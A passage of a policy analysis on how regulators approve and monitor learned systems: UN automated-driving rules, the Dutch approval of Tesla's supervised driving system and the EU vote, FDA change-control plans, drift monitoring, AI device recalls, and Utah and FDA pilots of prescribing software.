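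The American system is usually called self-certification, but it is not certification in the sense used here, because no regulator decides beforehand that the car is safe enough. Waymo needed no federal approval to release the software that drove past school buses. NHTSA, the federal regulator, could investigate only after something had gone wrong.

Self-certification lets companies gather evidence that no approval test could provide, such as Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. But while a company gathers that evidence, other road users bear a risk they haven't agreed to. Approval before sale protects them better from obvious faults, but it does much less against rare ones because no authority can test a car for hundreds of millions of miles.

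### The American rules in late 2026

Federal safety standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none tests whether a car can drive itself. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of these standards apply to unusual designs, such as cars without a steering wheel. That work removes obstacles to selling such cars but does not add a test of how well they drive.

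NHTSA is rewriting its voluntary advice on driving systems. According to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the agency opened a public consultation on July 31, 2026, which will run for at least a year. Federal rules would not require companies to follow the new chapters, which may cover safety cases, roadworks, emergency responders and remote assistance. Waymo has had trouble with the last three.

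Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance that both steers and controls speed. NHTSA (2026) asked for permission to collect these reports for three more years, with fewer requirements and more emphasis on information critical to safety. The reports help the agency find defects, but it can't calculate crash rates from them without knowing the distance driven.

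States can add their own rules, and California's come much closer to requiring approval before sale. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. A company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The state can narrow a permit quickly, as it did in November 2026 when it banned Waymo from freeways. Since July 2026, police have also been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Tesla's supervised system needs none of these permits because the person in the driver's seat is legally the driver.

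### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which do all the driving within their operating conditions. The regulations cover cars that may ask a person to take over and cars with no driver, but not driver assistance.

Countries adopted the rules in two votes under two treaties, and news reports gave different dates for when they take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about a month away, while an official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) expected January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) confirms the January date for Regulation No. 185. It is dated July 30, 2026, and gives countries six months to object.

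| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Main members | EU countries, Japan, United Kingdom | United States, China and Canada, plus several members of the other treaty |
| Effect | Authorities approve systems and recognise each other's approvals | Carmakers have no new duties until a country puts the text into its own law |
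| Date | About January 30, 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object | Adopted on June 24, 2026; each country sets its own date for carmakers |

The 1958 treaty has 62 members, so 13 would have to object to stop Regulation No. 185. That is unlikely, since more than half of the members voted on it in June, all in favour. The "month" in the news reports matches only the global technical regulation. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), of the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, expected that text to enter into force about a month after formal notification. Once in force, it still binds no carmaker until a country adopts it. The United States voted for the text, but NHTSA would have to write its own rule to make any of it compulsory there.

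A company applying under Regulation No. 185 must show the authority its safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities it uses to control risk from the first design until the last car leaves service. The authority audits this system and can find that nobody investigates near misses, or that developers grade their own tests. But a well-run company can still train a bad model, so the audit is only indirect evidence about the car's safety.

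The company also submits a safety case, which must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the company must show that each kind of test is credible. To validate a simulator, the company might repeat some track tests in simulation and compare the results. This requirement addresses one of the main weaknesses of simulated miles, but a simulator that matches the track on ordinary manoeuvres may still get rare dangers wrong.

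The rules don't specify how many miles or scenarios are enough. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The European Commission proposed guidance for judging whether testing is broad enough (GlobalAutoRegs lists it among the drafts from spring 2026). Assessors would consider the driving environment, the skills tested, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, though the Commission acknowledges that none of these is sufficient alone.

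The authority then runs its own confirmatory tests. Another Commission proposal would let the assessor choose scenarios based on the company's safety claims, and set them inside, at the edge of or outside the approved operating conditions. Testing outside those conditions matters because a car approved only for dry roads will eventually be caught in rain, and must recognise that it should stop. Some confirmatory tests may be run in simulation. If the authority uses the company's own simulator, the tests will repeat any errors in it.

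After approval, the company must report serious events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and send safety data every year. The cars must record what the driving system does. Sandhu and colleagues add that the framework assumes the software doesn't keep learning inside the car, so the authority at least assesses a fixed model.

Because these rules are flexible, two authorities may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. A pass-or-fail test gives the same result in every country, but developers can train for it, and a safety case can cover dangers that no standard test includes. As approvals count abroad, a company could apply to the authority it expects to be more lenient. In October 2026 a UN workshop began meeting to help authorities apply the rules in the same way, but the forum isn't due to adopt the official guidance until March 2027, after the regulation takes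 effect.

The text also contains requirements with no provision on how to assess them, and assessment provisions that match no requirement, as the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026. An aviation assessor who found such gaps between a program's requirements and its tests would return the program for correction.

### The competent and careful driver

An automated system must drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver. It is also harder to measure, because nobody has crash rates for competent and careful drivers alone.

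The draft guidance describes the standard as a general concept and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the standard. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the examples include approaches based on a reference driver or on behaviour, and that a manufacturer may use more than one approach.

An older UN regulation for automated lane keeping, No. 157, uses a model driver as its reference. This driver takes 1.15 seconds to judge a danger and start braking, and reaches full braking of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, 0.6 seconds later. At 16 metres per second, the driver needs about 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, the model driver hits it, so a machine that also hits it can still meet the standard. A machine with a half-second delay and slightly stronger brakes would stop in 24 metres, so it could perform far below its ability and still meet the standard.

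The model driver's speed matters more than its reactions. At 10 metres per second it would stop in about 21 metres, before reaching the obstacle. A careful person might well slow to that speed outside a school or beside a row of parked vans, but a comparison that begins when the obstacle appears leaves out that choice. A behaviour-based approach can include it, for example by requiring the car to slow down wherever its view is blocked. An assessor should want both approaches, because otherwise a car that drives carelessly can pass most tests by reacting quickly.

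### Rules that don't ask how the model learned

The UN rules are technology-neutral, as Gardner (2026) notes. The safety standard is the same whether a company uses a model trained on raw recordings, a model trained on expert demonstrations, or hand-written code. As in medicine, using expert guidance in training does not make approval easier.

Neutral rules can still be harder for some designs to satisfy. If a car crashes during approval testing, a proposal for the guidance would require the company to analyse the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the company would have to show, before approval, how it had dealt with the causes. Engineers can retrain an end-to-end model and show that it now passes similar tests, but they may never identify a cause in the usual sense. An authority has to decide whether passing those tests is enough.

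Japan raised this problem with the UN's working group on automated driving in October 2026. It proposed that the group first identify the issues with end-to-end systems, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then consider changing the rules. Japan's concerns include how hard it is to see why such a model made a decision, reproduce its behaviour and find the cause of a crash. The group plans at least two rounds of amendments and expects to finish the drafts by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). Until then, authorities will assess end-to-end models under rules that don't mention these difficulties.

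A separate UN group is working on AI in vehicles more generally. The United Kingdom and Germany proposed it in March 2025 because carmakers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions. According to the proposal, authorities and their test organisations "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes" (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025)). An authority can therefore have the legal power to audit a developer but no agreed way to judge whether a model was trained well.

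The group has made slow progress. By April 2026 it had drafted a catalogue of 23 risks, including black-box behaviour, distribution shift and too little test coverage, along with published standards that might help with each (GlobalAutoRegs). It also had a draft reference document, which was still unfinished in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026). The forum gave the group another year, until June 2027. The chairs then offered to help revise the draft because of "structural shortcomings" (GlobalAutoRegs). The finished document would be guidance rather than a test that a model has to pass. Sweden supported the group's revised terms of reference in March 2026 but said that, in the longer term, authorities also need clarity on how to assess the use of AI.

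At the group's October meeting in Tokyo, the Netherlands proposed a different solution. Developers would run an "AI management system" covering data, training, testing, changes and monitoring, and authorities would regulate how developers organise this work instead of setting technical requirements for each model. This would avoid product-specific AI tests, suit authorities with few machine-learning experts, and work for any design. But a developer could document every step carefully and still train a model that relies on a shortcut, like the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals.

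The United Kingdom has considered letting suppliers get a driving system approved separately from any car, so that several carmakers could install it. Authorities would not have to repeat the assessment for every car. However, the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear who was legally responsible for a failure. An end-to-end model also depends on the cameras' positions and the car's brakes, so each vehicle would still need some testing.

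### China's standard

China requires approval before sale but does not belong to the 1958 treaty, so European approvals don't automatically apply there. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved the country's first two car models that can drive themselves while a person stays ready to take over. One may drive itself only in congested traffic, at up to 50 km/h, on certain roads in Chongqing. The other may do so at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing.

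China used the draft global technical regulation for its mandatory national rules on automated driving. Its representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the Chinese version has additional and more detailed provisions to fit the country's regulatory system (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). A company that has prepared for the UN rules should therefore recognize the basic elements: a management system, a safety case, several kinds of testing, and monitoring in use. More detailed provisions would make results from different companies easier to compare and leave less to the individual assessor's judgment. They would also give developers a clearer target to train for, so an authority would need to keep some of its test scenarios secret.

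The ministry published a separate draft standard for driver assistance in September 2025. Among other things, it would require cars to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and the driver is watching the road.

### Tesla's European approval

Tesla's case is the closest example of how an authority handles a driving system that learned most of its behaviour. On April 10, 2026, RDW approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands as driver assistance. The approved version differs substantially from the American one, according to Electrek (2026), so the crashes NHTSA is investigating are not direct evidence about the Dutch version.

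The approval rests partly on UN Regulation No. 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Authorities could already approve hands-off driving on motorways under existing law, and BMW has approval for such a system that also changes lanes. Tesla's system goes further by letting drivers take their hands off the wheel in towns and on rural roads. According to the Finnish authority, Traficom, Tesla's system can also adapt its speed to other traffic when the detected speed limit is uncertain or wrong, which also departs from current rules.

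RDW used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law for the parts that the rules don't allow. This article lets an authority exempt new technology if the maker shows it is at least as safe as the rules require. The exemption at first applies only in the country that grants it. Other countries may recognise it, and an EU committee votes on whether to extend it to the whole Union. Ford had used the same article for hands-off motorway driving.

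RDW assessed the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after questions in the Dutch parliament, reports more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW made more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it, and had its own experts check Tesla's statistics.

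This investigation is serious and much more independent than self-certification requires. But its data covered only 1.8 million kilometres, or about 1.1 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, average American drivers would cause about 0.9 reported injuries over that distance, so an equally dangerous car would cause none about 42% of the time. The comparison must therefore have relied mainly on less serious events, or on too few injuries to show much. The data also came from test vehicles. If trained testers sat in them, they probably watched the road more closely than customers do.

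By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. At the American rate, human drivers would cause about 11 reported injuries over that distance. If "relevant" covers every injury, the record is good evidence that these cars, with their drivers watching, injure fewer people than average. But RDW doesn't define "relevant" or specify whether the system was switched on for the whole distance. The distance is also far too short to compare death rates, since average American drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths over it.

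RDW attributes the system's safety largely to how it monitors the driver. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver stops paying attention, the car warns them and eventually disables the system for a time. In April RDW concluded that this strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it described the system as "at least as safe as" the others. The weaker wording matches what Article 39 requires and is easier to defend.

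### The objections and the vote

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, opposes extending the approval on the present evidence. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objected that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities across Europe based on one national approval. ETSC's *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* argued that the system appears to go beyond even the planned changes to Regulation No. 171.

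ETSC also disputes RDW's statement that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* asked governments to wait until someone other than Tesla had publicly shown that the system improves safety and doesn't introduce new risks. RDW replies that it did not rely on Tesla's data alone, but that it cannot publish everything because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. This answers the charge that nobody checked, but people outside RDW still can't repeat the check. RDW could presumably publish its definition of a relevant incident without revealing Tesla's sensitive information.

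ETSC and RDW also disagree about how to investigate crashes in the other countries that have recognised the approval. ETSC found it unclear who would investigate them and how other countries would learn of the results. At a meeting on July 1, RDW answered that it would discuss the situation with the authorities of the country concerned. ETSC considers this insufficient because a fault in one car is also present in every other car with the same software. It wants investigations like those in aviation. RDW now requires regular reports from Tesla once a month instead of once a year.

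Swedish officials were among the Nordic and Dutch regulators who raised concerns about Tesla's system in emails obtained by Reuters. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* lists the system's tendency to speed, its safety on icy roads, and drivers' ability to bypass the features meant to stop them using a phone. The last concern is the most serious for RDW's argument, which depends on driver monitoring. Just Auto reported that Sweden might oppose EU-wide approval, although the Swedish Transport Agency, which represents the country on the committee, said only that it was assessing the matter.

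The authorities dealt with speeding first. On November 3, 2026, RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla, which cut how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In a 50 km/h zone, the car's top speed fell from 75 km/h to 55. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the longest braking distance fell from 2.25 to 1.21 times the distance at the limit. An assessor can check such a cap without knowing anything about the network. But the old margin had also passed an 18-month assessment, which suggests that RDW had accepted it as the driver's responsibility. The system was also renamed Tesla Assisted Driving.

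EU-wide approval needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Sweden has about 2% of the population, so it can't block the approval alone. By late November, 12 states had endorsed the system, according to Prior (2026). On December 4, France announced that it would vote in favour (Reuters, *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level*, 2026). National recognition doesn't guarantee a vote in favour. Estonia had recognised the Dutch approval but had not decided how to vote when Just Auto reported on it.

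The committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting. The agenda for its December 15 meeting allows a vote for the first time (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before any EU-wide approval (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

### What the Dutch authority certified

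RDW certified a learned driving system for use with a human supervising it, and wrote that a car with the system "is not self-driving". The approval is therefore little evidence that the system could drive safely alone.

An example shows why the two questions are separate. If the network makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 kilometres and the person catches 99% of these mistakes, the car crashes once every million kilometres. If Tesla then improves the network so that it makes such a mistake only once every 100,000 kilometres, but people come to trust it and catch only 90%, the crash record stays the same even though the network makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes.

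The example also shows that a better network may not make the car safer, because people find it hard to watch for something that almost never happens. Camera-based monitoring helps, but a camera can check where drivers are looking more easily than whether they have understood the danger. RDW's test runs could show how the car behaves and when the warnings come. An authority would need to study ordinary owners after months of use, when the novelty has worn off, to find out how often people catch the car's mistakes.

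A company that wanted to remove the driver would have to apply under Regulation No. 185, which doesn't let it rely on constant supervision. The network might be the same, but the safety case would need new evidence. Every mistake that a driver had corrected would count against the system, and someone would have to work out which of them would have ended in a crash.

Some authorities rely instead on the driver's legal responsibility. An Estonian official worried about speeding but said the country had recognised the approval because drivers remain responsible. The Danish road authority also holds drivers fully responsible for keeping to the speed limit. Holding drivers responsible determines who pays the fine, but it doesn't make them any more likely to notice in time that the car has failed to detect a pedestrian.

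## Keeping an approval valid after release

Regulators approve a model after tests of one version, on particular patients or roads, with users who are new to it. Afterwards, hospitals buy new scanners, developers retrain the model, and doctors or drivers who have seen it work many times check it less closely. Retraining leaves a record, but the other changes may not. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, point out that a model can get worse without any obvious failure, while the computers it runs on look normal. Lenz notes that American device makers have to repeat their checks after a design change. A model that deteriorates without a design change may therefore not trigger a check.

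### Changes agreed in advance

A device maker usually needs a new FDA submission for a significant change, which is slow if it retrains its model every few months. With a predetermined change control plan, the company describes its intended changes in the original application, the FDA reviews them along with the device, and the company can then make them without applying again. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) dates the first final guidance on these plans to December 2024. The August 2025 version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers all three routes to the US market and recommends a plan with three parts.

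Suppose a company has approval for a retinal screener that works with two types of camera, and it expects clinics to buy a third. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | Retrain the network with images from the third camera. The disease, the patients and the kind of result stay the same. |
| How to develop, test and release them | Test each new version on 200 patients with the disease whose images the developers have never used. Release it only if it detects at least 180 of them with the new camera and does as well as the approved version on the old cameras. |
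| The effects of the changes | Retraining could make the network worse on the old cameras or for some groups of patients, so the company reports results for each separately. |

If the retrained network passes, the company can release it straight away. If it detects only 170 of the 200 cases, the clinics have to keep using the old cameras. Detecting glaucoma, another eye disease, would be a new intended use outside the plan, so the company would need a new submission even if the network did it well.

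The pass mark in this example is fairly strict, since a version that really detects only 85% of cases would pass about 3% of the time. But if a company tried twelve such versions, each on new patients, the chance of at least one passing would be better than one in four. The plan should limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark for later ones. It should also compare every version with the one the FDA approved, so that small losses don't add up.

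Such a plan suits a narrow model whose developer controls the training. A plan is harder to write for a chatbot built on another firm's foundation model, because the chatbot's developer can't describe changes that the supplier hasn't decided on yet.

### Updates to vehicle software

The vehicle counterpart is UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in January 2021 (UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021)). A carmaker must pass an audit of how it manages updates before it can get type approval, but the regulation doesn't authorise any changes in advance. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the carmaker must be able to prove at any time which software runs on which type of vehicle, and whether an update affects the approval. If it does, the carmaker has to go back to the authority before releasing the update.

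Software that matters to an approval carries an identification number. UL Solutions, a testing company, gives the example of steering, which comes under UN Regulation No. 79. The number starts with "RX79", followed by the carmaker's own number for that software version. Records of these numbers would show which software was driving in the New Jersey Tesla crash, which was left unresolved in public. If an update fails halfway, the carmaker must be able to restore the earlier state.

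The regulation's weak point is that the carmaker first judges whether an update matters. Waymo's August 2025 release, in a country where the regulation doesn't apply, shows how that judgement can go wrong. Its new prediction method made the school-bus feature dangerous without changing the feature itself, so anyone who checked only for changes to that feature would have missed the problem.

Retraining can alter any part of an end-to-end model's behaviour, so the safest assumption is that every retraining affects the approval. An authority would then have to examine each release, and RDW spent 18 months on its first assessment of Tesla's system. Tests agreed in advance, as in the FDA's plans, would make this more manageable. They would need to cover old dangers as well as the one the developer was trying to fix, since Luo and colleagues found that teaching a model about hidden pedestrians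 made it worse at learning to stop at stop signs.

### How soon monitoring shows a drop

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs, such as the share of images from each scanner, or its outputs, such as the share of patients it flags. Both are easy to collect and available immediately, but the hospital can't tell from them whether the model is right, because a rise in flagged patients could come from a fault or a real outbreak. The most useful measure is sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model detects, but it takes much longer to estimate.

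If a clinic has ten true cases a month and the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, the expected number of missed cases rises from 1 a month to 1.5. A month with three misses is weak evidence of a problem, because a model that still detects 90% of cases would miss three or more in about 7% of months.

The clinic could set off an alarm after three misses in a month, or wait for four. It could also keep a running total that adds 7 points for each missed case and subtracts 1 for each detected case, but never goes below zero. At 90% sensitivity, the average change per case is

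0.10 × 7 − 0.90 × 1 = −0.2,

so the total tends to stay near zero. At 85%, the average change is

0.15 × 7 − 0.85 × 1 = +0.2,

and the total climbs. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum chart. The table compares the three alarms, assuming that the cases are independent.

| Alarm | Average time between false alarms at 90% | Average time to notice a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more misses in a month | 14 months | 6 months |
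| Four or more misses in a month | 78 months | 20 months |
| Running total reaches 40 | 80 months | 13 months |

The running total is better than waiting for four misses, because it gives about as few false alarms and detects the drop seven months sooner. But it still takes 13 months, during which the clinic would miss six or seven more patients than it would have without the drop. Larger drops show up faster. If sensitivity fell to 70%, even the four-miss alarm would go off after about three months on average.

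Ten clinics that pooled their cases would notice a fall in sensitivity to 85% across all of them in a little over a month, though at the same threshold they would get a false alarm about every eight months. Pooling doesn't help if only one clinic has a problem, for example because it bought a new camera. The pooled sensitivity would then fall only from 90% to 89.5%, so a hospital group needs to check each clinic's results as well as the pooled ones.

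These figures all assume that the clinic learns about every missed case, which it usually won't, because the model cleared those patients. If 1% of patients have the disease, the clinic sees about 1,000 patients a month and would have to re-examine nearly all of them to find every miss. If it re-examined a random tenth of those the model cleared, it would find about a tenth of the misses and take roughly ten times as long to notice the drop. Missed cases of slow diseases may also take years to appear.

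Driving is easier to monitor, at least for common harms. At the rate reported earlier, Waymo's cars, which drive 4 million miles a week, have about 11 injury crashes every four weeks. An alarm set at 17 crashes would have about an 85% chance of going off within four weeks if the rate doubled, and about a 5% chance if it hadn't changed. Deaths are far too rare for such an alarm to work.

Monitoring also has to cover the users. If radiologists overrule a model less often each month, the model may have improved or the radiologists may have stopped checking it. The hospital can tell which by having another radiologist read a sample of the same scans without seeing the model's output.

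There is little evidence of how well monitoring systems work in practice. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor, document and govern models in use. Many proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested one under realistic conditions or over a long period. They also rarely connected alarms to someone with the authority to act on them. A clinic should decide before release who can switch the model off and what staff will do without it.

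### What recalls reveal

When monitoring or complaints reveal a serious fault, a company may have to recall the device, which can mean correcting or removing it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared, AI-enabled devices against the agency's recall records up to November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of the total. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events.

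Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. That share could be inflated because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. The study also estimated how long devices went without a first recall, which largely avoids this problem, and early recalls were still more common. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, compared with less than 1% a year in the fourth and fifth years.

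Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. This is an association, and it relies on what companies reported publicly. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early, but they may also sell more units, giving more people a chance to notice a fault.

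A later study makes the link between missing validation and recalls less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled. Devices without information on clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall, but the uncertainty interval ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. Both studies associate missing validation with more recalls, and a device nobody tested on patients plausibly has more undiscovered faults. Neither study shows how many recalls a clinical study would have prevented.

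Recalls also undercount faults, because a device has to fail visibly before anyone recalls it, and the 2025 study excluded software updates that companies didn't label as recalls. Recalls can take years to resolve. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, said that regulators should either require proper human studies first or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (Johns Hopkins Carey Business School news release, quoted by Optometry Times, 2025). At present a regulator has to find a reason to remove a device, but if approvals expired, the company would have to produce evidence to keep it on sale.

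### Utah's prescription pilots

Releasing a system in stages can also limit early harm. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which software prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The software can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it refers anyone who needs something else to a clinician.

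ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the stages, as the company describes them:

| Stage | Patients | Checks by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
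| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral |

To move to the next stage, the software must reach 95% agreement with the physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. The agreement target is a reasonable filter, because software with a true agreement rate of 90% would have only about a 6% chance of reaching 95% in 100 cases. The safety target is weaker. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious event are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and even 500 patients without one would lower that limit only to 0.6%.

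The third stage depends mostly on harm being easy to notice. If the software treats 200 patients a month and 2% of its prescriptions are unsuitable, the monthly sample would take about two and a half months on average to include an unsuitable one. By then, about ten patients would have received one. Irritated skin would be noticed sooner because patients check in weekly, but a skin cancer that the software mistook for acne might not be.

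The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for twelve months but explicitly withholds the state's endorsement or approval, so the pilot is not certification. The agreement also bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's outputs, which gives the company a reason to find errors early.

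Utah's earlier pilot lacked that protection, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for 192 drugs in that pilot, and the company's terms of service disclaimed liability. The article also criticised the limited evidence before release and the lack of a plan for independent evaluation.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every prescription renewal (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026)). That is a good answer for the first stage but not for later stages, when the software will issue renewals before anyone checks them.

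In early results, physicians agreed with 91% of the software's renewal decisions, and with 97% after a second physician's review, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Nolla's 95% target lies between the two figures, so meeting such a target can depend on whose decision is final when physicians disagree. The state should set that rule beforehand and have physicians from outside the company check some of the cases.

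### The FDA's pilot

The FDA's TEMPO pilot, which began taking applications in January 2026, also lets companies collect evidence while they treat patients. It covers digital health devices in general, not just those that use generative AI. By August it had four participants. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* reports that two of them use generative AI: Limbic, the therapy company, and Cadence, whose tool helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication.

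FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits the exemption to devices used within a Medicare payment programme for certain chronic conditions. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the device must not pose a potential for serious risk. The FDA plans to select up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas and expects them to apply for ordinary authorisation later, using the data they collect.

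The FDA says it has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for these uses (*Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026)). Companies must still supply some evidence of safety and a reasonable expectation of benefit. Limbic has published a randomised trial of its therapy agents, but the other three have published little about how they designed their studies, according to Innolitics.

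TEMPO has no public targets like Nolla's 95% agreement. The FDA says a company might report every six months, as an example. RDW gets monthly reports on Tesla's system, although the new UN rules require routine safety data only once a year. If a company reports every six months, a fault that appears just after one report could affect patients for half a year before the FDA sees the figures, unless the company reports it separately.

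### Who bears the risk

The case for earlier release is strongest where people currently get no care. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Utah officials likewise point to long waits and a shortage of health workers. If the clinic with ten cases a month had no screening at all, a model with 85% sensitivity would find about 100 cases a year, and holding it back for another year of tests would leave those cases undetected.

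If specialists at the same clinic already found 90% of cases, replacing them with that model would mean six more missed cases a year. The clinic would save the specialists' time, but the patients with missed disease would be harmed, and monitoring would take about a year to detect the problem. Early release of the same model can therefore be justified in one place and not in another, which is a reason to base the decision on the stated use and the care the model would replace.

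Consent matters too. Nolla's patients choose the service, know that software is prescribing, and can message a physician. In TEMPO, a company may ask the FDA not to enforce the usual rules on informed consent and ethics review, which is hard to justify for devices whose effectiveness the agency hasn't evaluated. Pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the road with a driving system, so staged release on public roads calls for stronger evidence before the first stage and an independent authority that can stop the next one. Staged release may still be acceptable there, since no company could prove a very low death rate beforehand.

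Monitoring can reasonably replace premarket evidence only when errors show up quickly and do little harm. Acne treatment mostly meets those conditions, provided that someone outside the company counts the errors. If a regulator accepts less evidence at first, an expiry date like the one Dai proposes would at least keep a temporary exemption from becoming permanent when the company never finishes its study.
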